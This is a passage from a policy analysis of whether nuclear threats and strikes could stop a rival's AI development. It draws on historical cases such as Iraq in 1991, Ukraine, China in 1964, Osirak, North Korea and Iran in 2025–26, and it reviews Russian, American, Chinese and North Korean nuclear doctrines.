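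The third reason is weaker than it looks. Baker told Aziz specifically that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to overthrow the regime. Iraq could reasonably have taken that warning more seriously than a letter covering three different acts. But this is at least as much evidence that Saddam feared losing power as that he feared a nuclear strike.

*Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter on how Iraqi leaders saw the danger, reports that they thought the United States had reasons not to use nuclear weapons. These included the risk to oil supplies and to US allies in the region, which Iraq could attack with chemical weapons. The leaders also prepared for a nuclear strike in case they were wrong. They took the possibility seriously without treating it as certain, which is roughly what an ambiguous threat is meant to achieve. It is still unclear whether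 this changed their decision.

During the same crisis, Iraq refused demands from the United States and its allies to leave Kuwait. The American nuclear arsenal may have helped to deter one act, but it did not persuade Saddam to give up territory he had already seized.

### The commitment trap

Even if the threat did work, Sagan thinks the United States should not repeat it. A government judging whether a president would carry out a nuclear threat considers American interests, the likely retaliation, the president's general reputation and whether the world would regard the response as legitimate. The threat itself changes only what the president would lose by not following through (*R* in the previous section) and leaves these other factors unchanged. So a threat can deter more only by making the president more likely to use nuclear weapons if deterrence fails, which Sagan calls the commitment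 trap.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an enemy will use chemical weapons, and a 1% chance that the president would then respond with a nuclear weapon. The overall chance of nuclear use is 0.2%. A nuclear threat might cut the chance of a chemical attack to 10%, but if an attack came anyway, the chance of a nuclear response might rise to 30%. The overall chance of nuclear use would then be 3%, fifteen times what it was.

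Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so Sagan can't point to a president who used one because an earlier threat had committed him to it. His best example is Kennedy in 1962, who felt bound by a fairly vague threat. In September Kennedy warned against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When the Americans found them in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He thought that doing nothing after his warning would increase the danger, and he ordered a naval blockade.

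Bush avoided the trap by deciding privately not to use nuclear weapons, and Iraq never tested him. But he and Baker later revealed that decision in their memoirs. Sagan worries that a future president will have to make a more explicit threat so that it doesn't look like another bluff, and will then be under more pressure to carry it out. He recommends threatening devastating conventional retaliation instead.

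### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia has made both kinds of threat since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. President Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. NATO countries did not send troops to fight in Ukraine or shoot down Russian aircraft there, and American officials said publicly that they wanted to avoid a third world war. Keeping NATO out of the fighting was the threats' greatest success, although NATO governments already knew about Russia's arsenal and might have stayed out without the threats.

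The threats had less effect on arms deliveries. Western governments repeatedly refused to supply a weapon and then supplied it months or years later. In March 2022 the United States turned down a Polish plan to transfer MiG-29 fighters through an American base, and Poland sent some itself a year later. Germany and the United States promised tanks in January 2023, and F-16 fighters reached Ukraine in summer 2024. But Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, never agreed to send Taurus cruise missiles.

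Fear of escalation was one reason for these delays, as American and German leaders said. But pilots also needed training, stocks were small, and some officials doubted that particular weapons were worth their cost, so it is hard to say how many months of delay the nuclear threats caused.

Ukraine and its supporters also crossed lines that Russia had appeared to draw:

- In September 2022 Putin promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing. Russia then claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, and in November Ukraine retook Kherson, the capital of one of them.
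- In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded the Kursk region, which is internationally recognized as Russian.
- In September 2024 Putin said that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles into Russia would mean NATO was at war with Russia. The United States gave permission in November. Russia broadened its published nuclear doctrine and fired a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.
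- In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable bombers at bases deep inside Russia.

Russia did not respond to any of these with a nuclear weapon, and it still had not used one by October 2026, more than four and a half years into the war. That does not prove the threats were empty. American officials took the danger seriously in the fall of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating. The West was in effect using salami tactics, supplying a slightly more powerful weapon each time and waiting to see what Russia did, and crossing each line slowly may have kept the risk down. Downes and Glaser still considered the danger of nuclear compellence in Ukraine significant in 2024.

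### A demand to stop AI research

Nuclear weapons have a better record of deterring attacks than of getting other states to meet demands. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, found that opponents of nuclear-armed states hold back from violence, although these states face crises about as often as others do. But this finding is about attacks, and training an AI model is not an attack. Iraq is a closer comparison because the forbidden act, killing American soldiers with poison gas, was not nuclear, but it was still an act of war.

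The arms deliveries to Ukraine are closer still to the AI case in one respect, since Russia was trying to deter steps that did not directly attack it. If they are a guide, a nuclear threat over future AI work would make a rival hesitate and proceed in smaller steps. That might be useful to a government that wants only to delay superintelligence by a year or two. But Western countries were helping another country and could wait without much harm to themselves, whereas a government developing its own AI might think it would lose the race by waiting.

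There is much less evidence that nuclear threats can make a state stop work already under way. Of the ten nuclear demands, Khrushchev's two over West Berlin are probably the most similar, because he was asking nuclear-armed countries to give up something they already had and valued. He failed both times. The demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba was smaller, and American aircraft could check compliance by photographing the sites.

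Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats could work if the stakes were exceedingly high, and in none of the failures they list was the threatener's own survival at stake. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it would be in a situation their data don't cover, so a 20% success rate may underestimate its chances. But a rival that saw the stakes the same way would have less reason to back down than most of the targets in the data.

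Surprise might make a nuclear threat over a training run more effective, since no government is known to have made one. But on Downes and Glaser's account, surprise favors a state that can do much more nuclear damage than it would suffer. Such a threat might work against a country that hosts large data centers but has no nuclear weapons, such as the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China would have that advantage over the other, because each could retaliate. If a threat between them failed, the president who made it would be under pressure to act, as Kennedy was in October 1962 because of what he had said the month before.

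## What happened when states declared a rival's nuclear program intolerable?

No government is known to have threatened force over a rival's AI development, but several have told a rival that it may not have nuclear weapons. Those cases are the closest precedent for forbidding a technology. A nuclear program, like a large AI project, is expensive and technically difficult, may have civilian uses, and frightens other countries because of what its owner could do once it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

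### The United States and China, 1963–64

Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, during the crisis over Quemoy and the other offshore islands. A second crisis in 1958 and American nuclear deployments on Taiwan strengthened his resolve, so the nuclear threats of the 1950s probably encouraged the program that Washington later wanted to stop. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that by January 1963 President Kennedy feared a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". He was vaguer in public, speaking that August of a "menacing situation" and saying he would like to take some steps to make it less likely. The columnist Stewart Alsop then wrote that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China "by whatever means".

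The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already listed the options in April, including blockades, raids by Chinese Nationalists, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate and, even if forced to sign a test ban, might not keep its word. But LeMay thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. American officials therefore sounded out the Soviets in May and July 1963, and again in September 1964, but they were never interested. Khrushchev said having the bomb would make China "more restrained", because the countries without one shouted the loudest.

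The options for acting without Moscow were poor. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. The CIA and Taiwan considered a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could really carry 300 to 500 men to a plant as remote as the one at Baotou without being shot down.

In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most careful study of a possible attack on China's nuclear program. He saw some benefits, chiefly that India and Japan would have less reason to build bombs. But he thought an attack would delay the program by only four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Since he did not expect a nuclear China to behave much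 more aggressively, he concluded that the threat did not justify the risk.

That September another official suggested that the secretary of state hint publicly at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil the attack and give it an excuse for having a nuclear program. More generally, a government has to announce a threat to destroy something if the threat is to deter, but the announcement gives the other side time to hide, disperse or bury the target.

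President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one on October 16, 1964. CIA analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou, but there was no such reactor there. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had been producing suitable uranium since January. American aircraft had photographed the plant repeatedly, and Robert Johnson's study had called it possibly "incompleteable". The day before the explosion, CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months. Planners had thought a sabotage team could destroy the Baotou site, but a raid there would have left the uranium plant untouched.

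Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good, because China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power. They are probably right, but tolerating China's bomb had drawbacks too. George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued at the time that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the bomb's effect on other countries. India tested a nuclear device ten years later, and Pakistan followed.

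### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In 1969, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites, five years after refusing to discuss such an attack. That August, with Soviet and Chinese troops fighting on the border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck the sites. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was serious.

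By then China had a small arsenal, including hydrogen bombs. It agreed to resume border talks, which is why Downes and Glaser count the Soviet threat in August as a success. But the threat did not stop China's nuclear program. China kept its weapons and held two more nuclear tests in September.

### The Begin Doctrine

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, declared afterwards that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction for use against it, and that the raid set a precedent for future Israeli governments. This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

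Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid succeeded in the narrow sense. But it also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, according to Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources. The raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the covert program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of having a bomb. Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the Tuwaitha site, where Osirak had stood, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

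Defenders of the raid can reply that the slower route delayed Iraq by years, and that Saddam might otherwise have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. This depends on what he would have done with Osirak. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had tried. If so, the raid replaced a modest danger that inspectors could watch with a larger, hidden one. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors later found more than twenty and were mostly responsible for ending the program.

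The doctrine's clearest success came in Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert that American intelligence officials later identified as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to order an American strike. Israel said nothing officially for more than ten years, partly so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could deny that there was anything to avenge. Assad did not retaliate, and his workers cleared the site. Syria had depended on foreign help for a single reactor, and within four years it was in a civil war, so it was in no position to start again. Israel's silence may have helped as much as the bombing did, but a government that relies on public red lines gives up that advantage.

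### American declarations about Iraq and North Korea

In January 2002 Bush named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil", and his national security strategy that September said the United States would act against emerging threats before they were fully formed. The strategy called this preemption, although it was prevention in the sense used here. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely because of the weapons of mass destruction Saddam was thought to have. American inspectors later concluded that his nuclear program had ended in 1991. The CIA, which had underestimated China's program in 1964, had overestimated Iraq's. Almost 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis died in the war that followed.

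The invasion may have frightened other governments. Libya gave up its nuclear program nine months later. It had been negotiating before the war, its program was not far along, and it wanted relief from sanctions. Even so, Libya is probably the best example of a threat of force helping to end a nuclear program without an attack. American intelligence agencies also judged that Iran stopped working on a warhead in the fall of 2003, though they attributed this mainly to the exposure of its secret sites and the resulting pressure.

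Such declarations failed most clearly with North Korea. President Clinton said in 1993 that it could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb. The next year the Pentagon prepared a plan to strike its reactor, but the two countries instead made a deal that froze the reactor. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In 2003 President Bush said that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, and in 2006 North Korea tested one. Bush then warned it against giving nuclear weapons to anyone else. In January 2017 Donald Trump wrote "It won't happen!" about North Korea's plan for a missile that could reach the United States. North Korea tested such missiles that July.

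At each step an American president declared something unacceptable, then accepted it and set a new limit. The main reason was that Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, so North Korea could do terrible damage in reply long before it had a nuclear weapon. *K*, the cost of carrying out the threat, was already too high in 1994 and kept rising.

### Iran

American and Israeli leaders said for two decades that they would not let Iran have a nuclear weapon. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line at roughly the amount of medium-enriched uranium Iran would need for one bomb. Iran stayed below it for the next few years by converting some of its stock into another form. The line may have worked because inspectors could measure the stock and both sides knew where the line was. A 2015 agreement set much tighter limits, but Trump withdrew from it in 2018. From 2021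 Iran enriched uranium to 60% purity, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons.

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States soon joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had no credible indication that Iran had a coordinated weapons program. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

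U.S. officials disagreed from the start about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* contrasts Trump's statement that they had "obliterated" the program with a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which suggested that Iran had moved much of the uranium beforehand and had lost months, not years. The CIA's director said newer intelligence showed far worse damage. Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, reportedly after giving warning, and hurt nobody. For a few months, the June campaign seemed to show that an attacker could do great damage to a nuclear program while suffering little harm itself.

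After the bombing, inspectors could no longer monitor much of Iran's nuclear program. Iran had told the IAEA on June 12 about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It hadn't been able to check the stockpile of enriched uranium either. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused even to discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites.

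The dispute continued after the strikes. Iran and the United States held talks in February 2026, and the head of Iran's atomic agency publicly suggested diluting the 60% enriched uranium, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They called the attack "pre-emptive", according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026), but the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) says that Trump had no evidence of an imminent nuclear threat.

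This time Iran hit back hard, attacking targets across the Gulf, including Amazon's data centers. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June stopped the large-scale fighting, but both sides kept trading strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. In one exchange in June, Iran answered American airstrikes by firing at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to the Associated Press's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026). In early December the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iranian officials were warning that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would. Nine months into the war, Trump said he had stopped looking for a deal, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

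The attackers can fairly claim that Iran has no known bomb and has lost the enrichment plants it ran openly. But former Israeli security officials quoted in Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) believe Iran still has highly enriched uranium, advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) calls a growing source of alarm.

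American demands also changed. In February Trump wanted a deal that covered missiles as well as nuclear weapons. In October Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, and Murphy could not tell exactly what he meant. Bombs fell during negotiations twice, in June 2025 and February 2026. Schelling argued that a threat needs a matching assurance, but Iran had little reason to think that giving up enrichment would keep it safe. Other governments that receive such a demand will have noticed this.

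### Which programs do states attack?

These cases are famous and may be unusual. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found three things that made this much more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country building the weapons, and differing foreign policies. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not how the cases were classified.

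Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programs. States accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would be a serious threat to them. This is evidence against the assumption that a government would never do something as reckless as bombing a rival's AI project.

But the finding does not easily extend to nuclear retaliation. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that were already under way, as when Allied forces attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, or when Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s. In such wars the target was already fighting as hard as it could, so the attacker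 had less to lose. The plans against China suggest that fear of retaliation can help stop a president from ordering an attack, even if it may not stop officials from considering one.

### Retaliation, destruction and recovery

Most outcomes depended on whether the target could retaliate, whether an attacker could find and destroy the program, and whether the program recovered.

| Case | What the threatener did | Could the target retaliate? | Could an attacker find and destroy the program? | Did the program recover? |
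|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Planned an attack, then held back | Yes, against Taiwan and American bases | Doubtful; the CIA misread the main sites | No attack; bomb in 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Threatened an attack | Yes, with nuclear weapons | Doubtful; China already had bombs | No attack; program continued |
| Iraq, 1981 | Bombed a reactor | Barely, during its war with Iran | The reactor, but not the expertise | Yes, in secret |
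| Iraq, 2003 | Invaded | Hardly at all outside Iraq | There was no program left | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Bombed a reactor | Yes, but it chose not to | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No |
| North Korea, 1993–2017 | Threatened and negotiated | Yes, against Seoul | Less and less | No attack; bomb by 2006 |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Bombed repeatedly | Yes, across the Gulf | The known plants, but perhaps not the uranium | Unclear in late 2026 |

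An AI project in the United States or China would not meet the first of these conditions. No state in the table attacked one that had nuclear weapons. North Korea's artillery alone was enough to deter an attack, and Iran kept a war going for nine months without a bomb. If the United States or China destroyed one of the other's data centers, the country attacked could retaliate with much more force than North Korea or Iran could. Fuhrmann and Kreps's predictors only partly fit the US-China relationship. China is an autocratic rival whose interests are opposed to those of the United States, but the two countries have not fought a war with each other since Korea.

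A data center that draws as much power as a city is much harder to hide than a hall of centrifuges inside a mountain, and its owner often advertises it. However, the Americans knew where Lanzhou was and still misjudged what was going on inside, and an outsider looking at a data center would also struggle to tell what is happening there. Destroying the product is also harder than destroying Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium, wherever they are, because a developer can copy a model's weights to another building before the bombers arrive.

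The delay would also be shorter. Robert Johnson expected an attack on China to delay its nuclear program by four or five years, so a ten-year delay would have taken two or three attacks. The fastest-built large data centers take under two years, so delaying AI development for ten years would take at least five attacks. An attacker might still think this worthwhile because AI advances so quickly. If the record for computing power at one site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in two years, so a developer that lost all its large sites could fall too far behind to catch up. A Chinese developer would also struggle to replace advanced chips that it cannot freely buy. This is the best argument that bombing would work better against AI than it did against nuclear programs. It holds only if the victim doesn't respond by bombing the attacker's data centers, which are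 just as exposed.

Iraq's response to the Osirak raid is perhaps the most worrying precedent. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can push a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, particularly if the target's capabilities are already advanced. Most leading AI projects belong to companies that sell their models to the public. If a rival state bombed one, the company's government could move the surviving staff and weights into a secret military program with more money and less interest in safety.

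Unlike a nuclear program, an AI company that expected an attack could also publish its model weights, and air strikes could not undo the release. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

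## Do existing nuclear doctrines cover AI?

American presidents said they would not tolerate a North Korean or Iranian bomb, mostly in speeches and interviews. Governments choose their words more carefully when they explain what their own nuclear weapons are for. Several publish a nuclear doctrine, which usually includes a declaratory policy, a public statement of when the government might use the weapons. A government that wanted its rivals to expect a nuclear response to an AI training run could put the warning in its declaratory policy.

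As of early December 2026, no nuclear-armed state was known to have a published doctrine that names training runs or other AI development as a reason for using nuclear weapons. But a doctrine can cover AI without naming it. If it allows a nuclear response to a certain kind of attack, it could also apply when that attack is carried out with AI. A government might also fear AI that could find its missiles and submarines, even if nobody had fired at them. AI development itself is a third case, because the rival is only building a model, not using it to attack or to find weapons.

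| Could the doctrine justify nuclear use? | AI used in an attack | AI able to expose nuclear forces | AI development as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes, if the attack disrupts nuclear retaliation | Not until somebody acts on it | No |
| United States | Yes, if the damage is severe enough | Not until somebody acts on it | No |
| China | No, unless the attack is nuclear, though some officers want exceptions | No | No |
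| North Korea | Yes, if the attack endangers nuclear command | Perhaps, under a catch-all clause | Perhaps, under the same clause |

### Russia's two lists

President Putin signed Russia's current nuclear doctrine on November 19, 2024, replacing the "Basic Principles" of 2020. The doctrine still seems to have been in force in spring 2026, when Russia sent a report to a nuclear treaty conference. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* says the report mostly repeats existing policy documents, including the 2024 doctrine.

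The official English version, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), contains two lists that are easy to confuse. The first has ten "military risks" that Russia wants nuclear deterrence to neutralize, up from six in 2020. Among them are a potential adversary's nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and combat drones, the expansion of military alliances, and large exercises near Russia's borders. The second list has only five entries. These are the conditions under which Russia might actually use nuclear weapons:

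- It has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies.
- An adversary uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces abroad.
- An adversary's actions affect critical infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".
- Aggression with conventional weapons creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
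- It has reliable data that a massive wave of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has taken off and is crossing its border.

The first list covers risks that Russia says "can evolve into military threats", which it deters by keeping its forces ready at all times, including in peacetime. These risks are not conditions for nuclear use. If they were, those conditions would have been met every day since Russia signed the document, because the United States has nuclear weapons and NATO regularly holds exercises near Russia.

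Missile defense is the most useful comparison for AI, because it is the only entry on Russia's list of risks that mentions a potential adversary's "development" of something. Like superintelligence, a very good missile defense could leave Russia unable to retaliate. The United States is openly developing one, called Golden Dome, and by August 2026 all twelve companies competing to build its space-based interceptors had passed the first of four milestones, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Russia has responded to American missile defenses mainly by developing weapons to get around them, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Rivals should expect a similar response if Russia added superintelligence to its list of risks, but they would have much more reason to worry if Russia added it to its conditions for using nuclear weapons.

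Training an AI model does not meet Russia's condition for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, because it is neither aggression nor a use of weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that the 2020 doctrine allowed such a response when an attack threatened "the very existence of the state". *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (Kacprzyk, 2024) traces that wording back to 2010 and concludes that the new wording, which refers to a critical threat to sovereignty, lowers the threshold. A Russian official who thought American superintelligence would leave the country defenseless could easily call it such a threat, but the condition also requires aggression with conventional weapons.

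The condition about infrastructure is broader because the adversary's actions don't have to be violent. It would cover an AI-run cyberattack that cut Russian commanders off from their missiles, even if nobody died. It probably wouldn't cover AI that only tracked Russian submarines, because the submarines could still fire.

These limits could change quickly. Putin outlined the 2024 revision in late September and signed it eight weeks later, so Russia could add a new condition during a rival's training run.

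### What the United States says it might answer with nuclear weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples are attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or nuclear command and warning systems. The 2010 review also mentioned extreme circumstances, but NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, argues that the new examples dramatically changed what counts as extreme. According to Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018), a leaked draft of the 2018 review referred specifically to attacks in space and cyberspace, but the Pentagon replaced that line with a more general one.

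The published wording is close to Farrell and Glaser's effects-based starting point, because it concerns what an attack hits and how much it matters, regardless of the means used. An AI-run attack that shut down the power grid for weeks could qualify, even though the wording doesn't mention AI. A training run would not, since it does no damage. But the list of examples is open-ended, and the Pentagon says it wants to keep "some ambiguity" about when it would use nuclear weapons, so a rival can't treat the omission of AI as a promise not to use them over AI development.

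Two other passages in the 2018 review come closer to AI development. One covers breakthroughs that would leave American nuclear forces or their command systems "highly vulnerable to attack". *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken 2026) describes AI that tracks submarines and mobile missiles, the kind of breakthrough the Pentagon had in mind. The review says such a breakthrough would change what forces and policies the United States needs, but it does not propose punishing whoever made it.

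The other passage qualifies the United States' promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none and keep their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2018 the United States reserved the right to adjust this promise as "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies" evolve and spread. Britain made a similar reservation in its 2021 Integrated Review, which mentions "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" to weapons of mass destruction. The British phrase is probably the nearest any of these governments has come to naming advanced AI. But both reservations only allow a government to withdraw its promise, which applies to countries without nuclear weapons, such as the United Arab Emirates, and never applied to China or Russia.

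The Biden administration narrowed the American position somewhat. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) calls deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons, but keeps "a narrow range of contingencies" in which they might also deter other attacks with "strategic effect". The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but decided against it because competitors were developing and fielding non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. Still, the only stated occasion for first use was an attack, not the development of such weapons.

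The 2022 review also forbids one foreign program, saying that Iran "will not be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon". It does not back that statement with a nuclear threat, and says the United States relies on non-nuclear superiority to deter Iranian aggression in the region as long as Iran has no bomb. Threatening nuclear use over a Chinese computing project would be a big step for the Pentagon if it did not make that threat to stop a nuclear program in a country that couldn't retaliate in kind.

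### The 2026 strategy review

The Trump administration has not replaced the 2022 document with another full posture review. In March 2026 a Pentagon official told Congress that the department was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the review at a conference in Omaha on August 5.

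NBC News reported the same day that the review would emphasize shorter-range tactical weapons for a regional war with Russia or China and put less weight on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. The report relied on five people familiar with the plans and described internal planning, not adopted policy, as IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* points out. Colby and Correll both said that declaratory policy had not changed. Colby also said the Pentagon would not release the review publicly, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), so outsiders may never be able to check the details.

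In its National Defense Strategy, the administration promises that the United States will never be "left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail", but CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* finds little nuclear detail in it. As of late 2026, the position shared by the 2018 and 2022 reviews therefore still stands, and the United States might use nuclear weapons first after a severe non-nuclear attack.

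Colby's case for tactical weapons is a newer version of Kaufmann's objection to massive retaliation. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) quotes him warning that a president might refuse to carry out a strategic strike whose costs were "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". Colby wants limited options for cases where American survival is not at stake. If a small nuclear strike led to a small reply, *K*, the cost of carrying out a threat, would fall, and a nuclear threat over an AI project would become somewhat easier to believe. But nobody can guarantee that the other side would keep its reply small.

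In 2022, when Colby was out of government, he and a co-author recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on China's defense industry as well as its troops in a possible war over Taiwan. The targets might include a data center that served the Chinese military, but the reason for striking it would be that the two countries were already fighting. In his testimony to the Senate in September 2026, which Klippenstein (2026) published in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Colby describes the new options as a way of deterring or responding to "a nuclear contingency", a phrase that does not describe a training run well.

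### China's promise and its possible exceptions

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. It repeated the promise in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to AI development, to AI that can find Chinese missiles, and even to a devastating AI-run attack, as long as the attacker uses no nuclear weapons.

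Some people doubt that China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first in every case. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired missiles at Chinese territory in a conflict over Taiwan. The government said this was his personal opinion. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military have noted that some Chinese officers want to spell out exceptions, such as when a conventional attack threatened to destroy the country's nuclear forces or bring down its government.

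All these exceptions involve an attack on China. They might matter if American AI disabled Chinese missiles, but they don't cover an American model that could do so and hadn't. More fundamentally, Chinese leaders might abandon any promise if they thought the country's survival was at risk. A Chinese nuclear threat over an American training run would publicly break a commitment of more than sixty years, which would damage China's reputation but also convince many people that China was serious.

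### North Korea's catch-all clause

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 is much broader. It calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces, and AI could carry out such an attack. The Modern War Institute reads this passage as a sign of possible interest in full automation. The law also allows nuclear use in a catastrophic crisis for the state and its people that leaves no other way to respond. That clause doesn't require an attack, so North Korea's leaders could apply it to a rival's superintelligence if they believed it would destroy them. There is no sign that they had AI in mind, and they more likely wanted a clause that covered anything they had failed to foresee.

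### Official statements about AI and nuclear weapons

When governments have written about AI and nuclear weapons together, they have almost always said that people should control the decision to launch. The United States made this commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds it unclear whether either country has acted on it since. Congress adopted a similar principle in the defense act for 2025, and the Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026 in a report for an NPT conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

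These statements restrict how a government uses AI in its own nuclear forces, but do not limit the AI that a rival may build. They are also vague. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher cited by the Modern War Institute, points out that it is unclear whether keeping a human "in the loop" includes having people assess the early-warning data that a president would act on. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* adds that the major nuclear powers have not agreed on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

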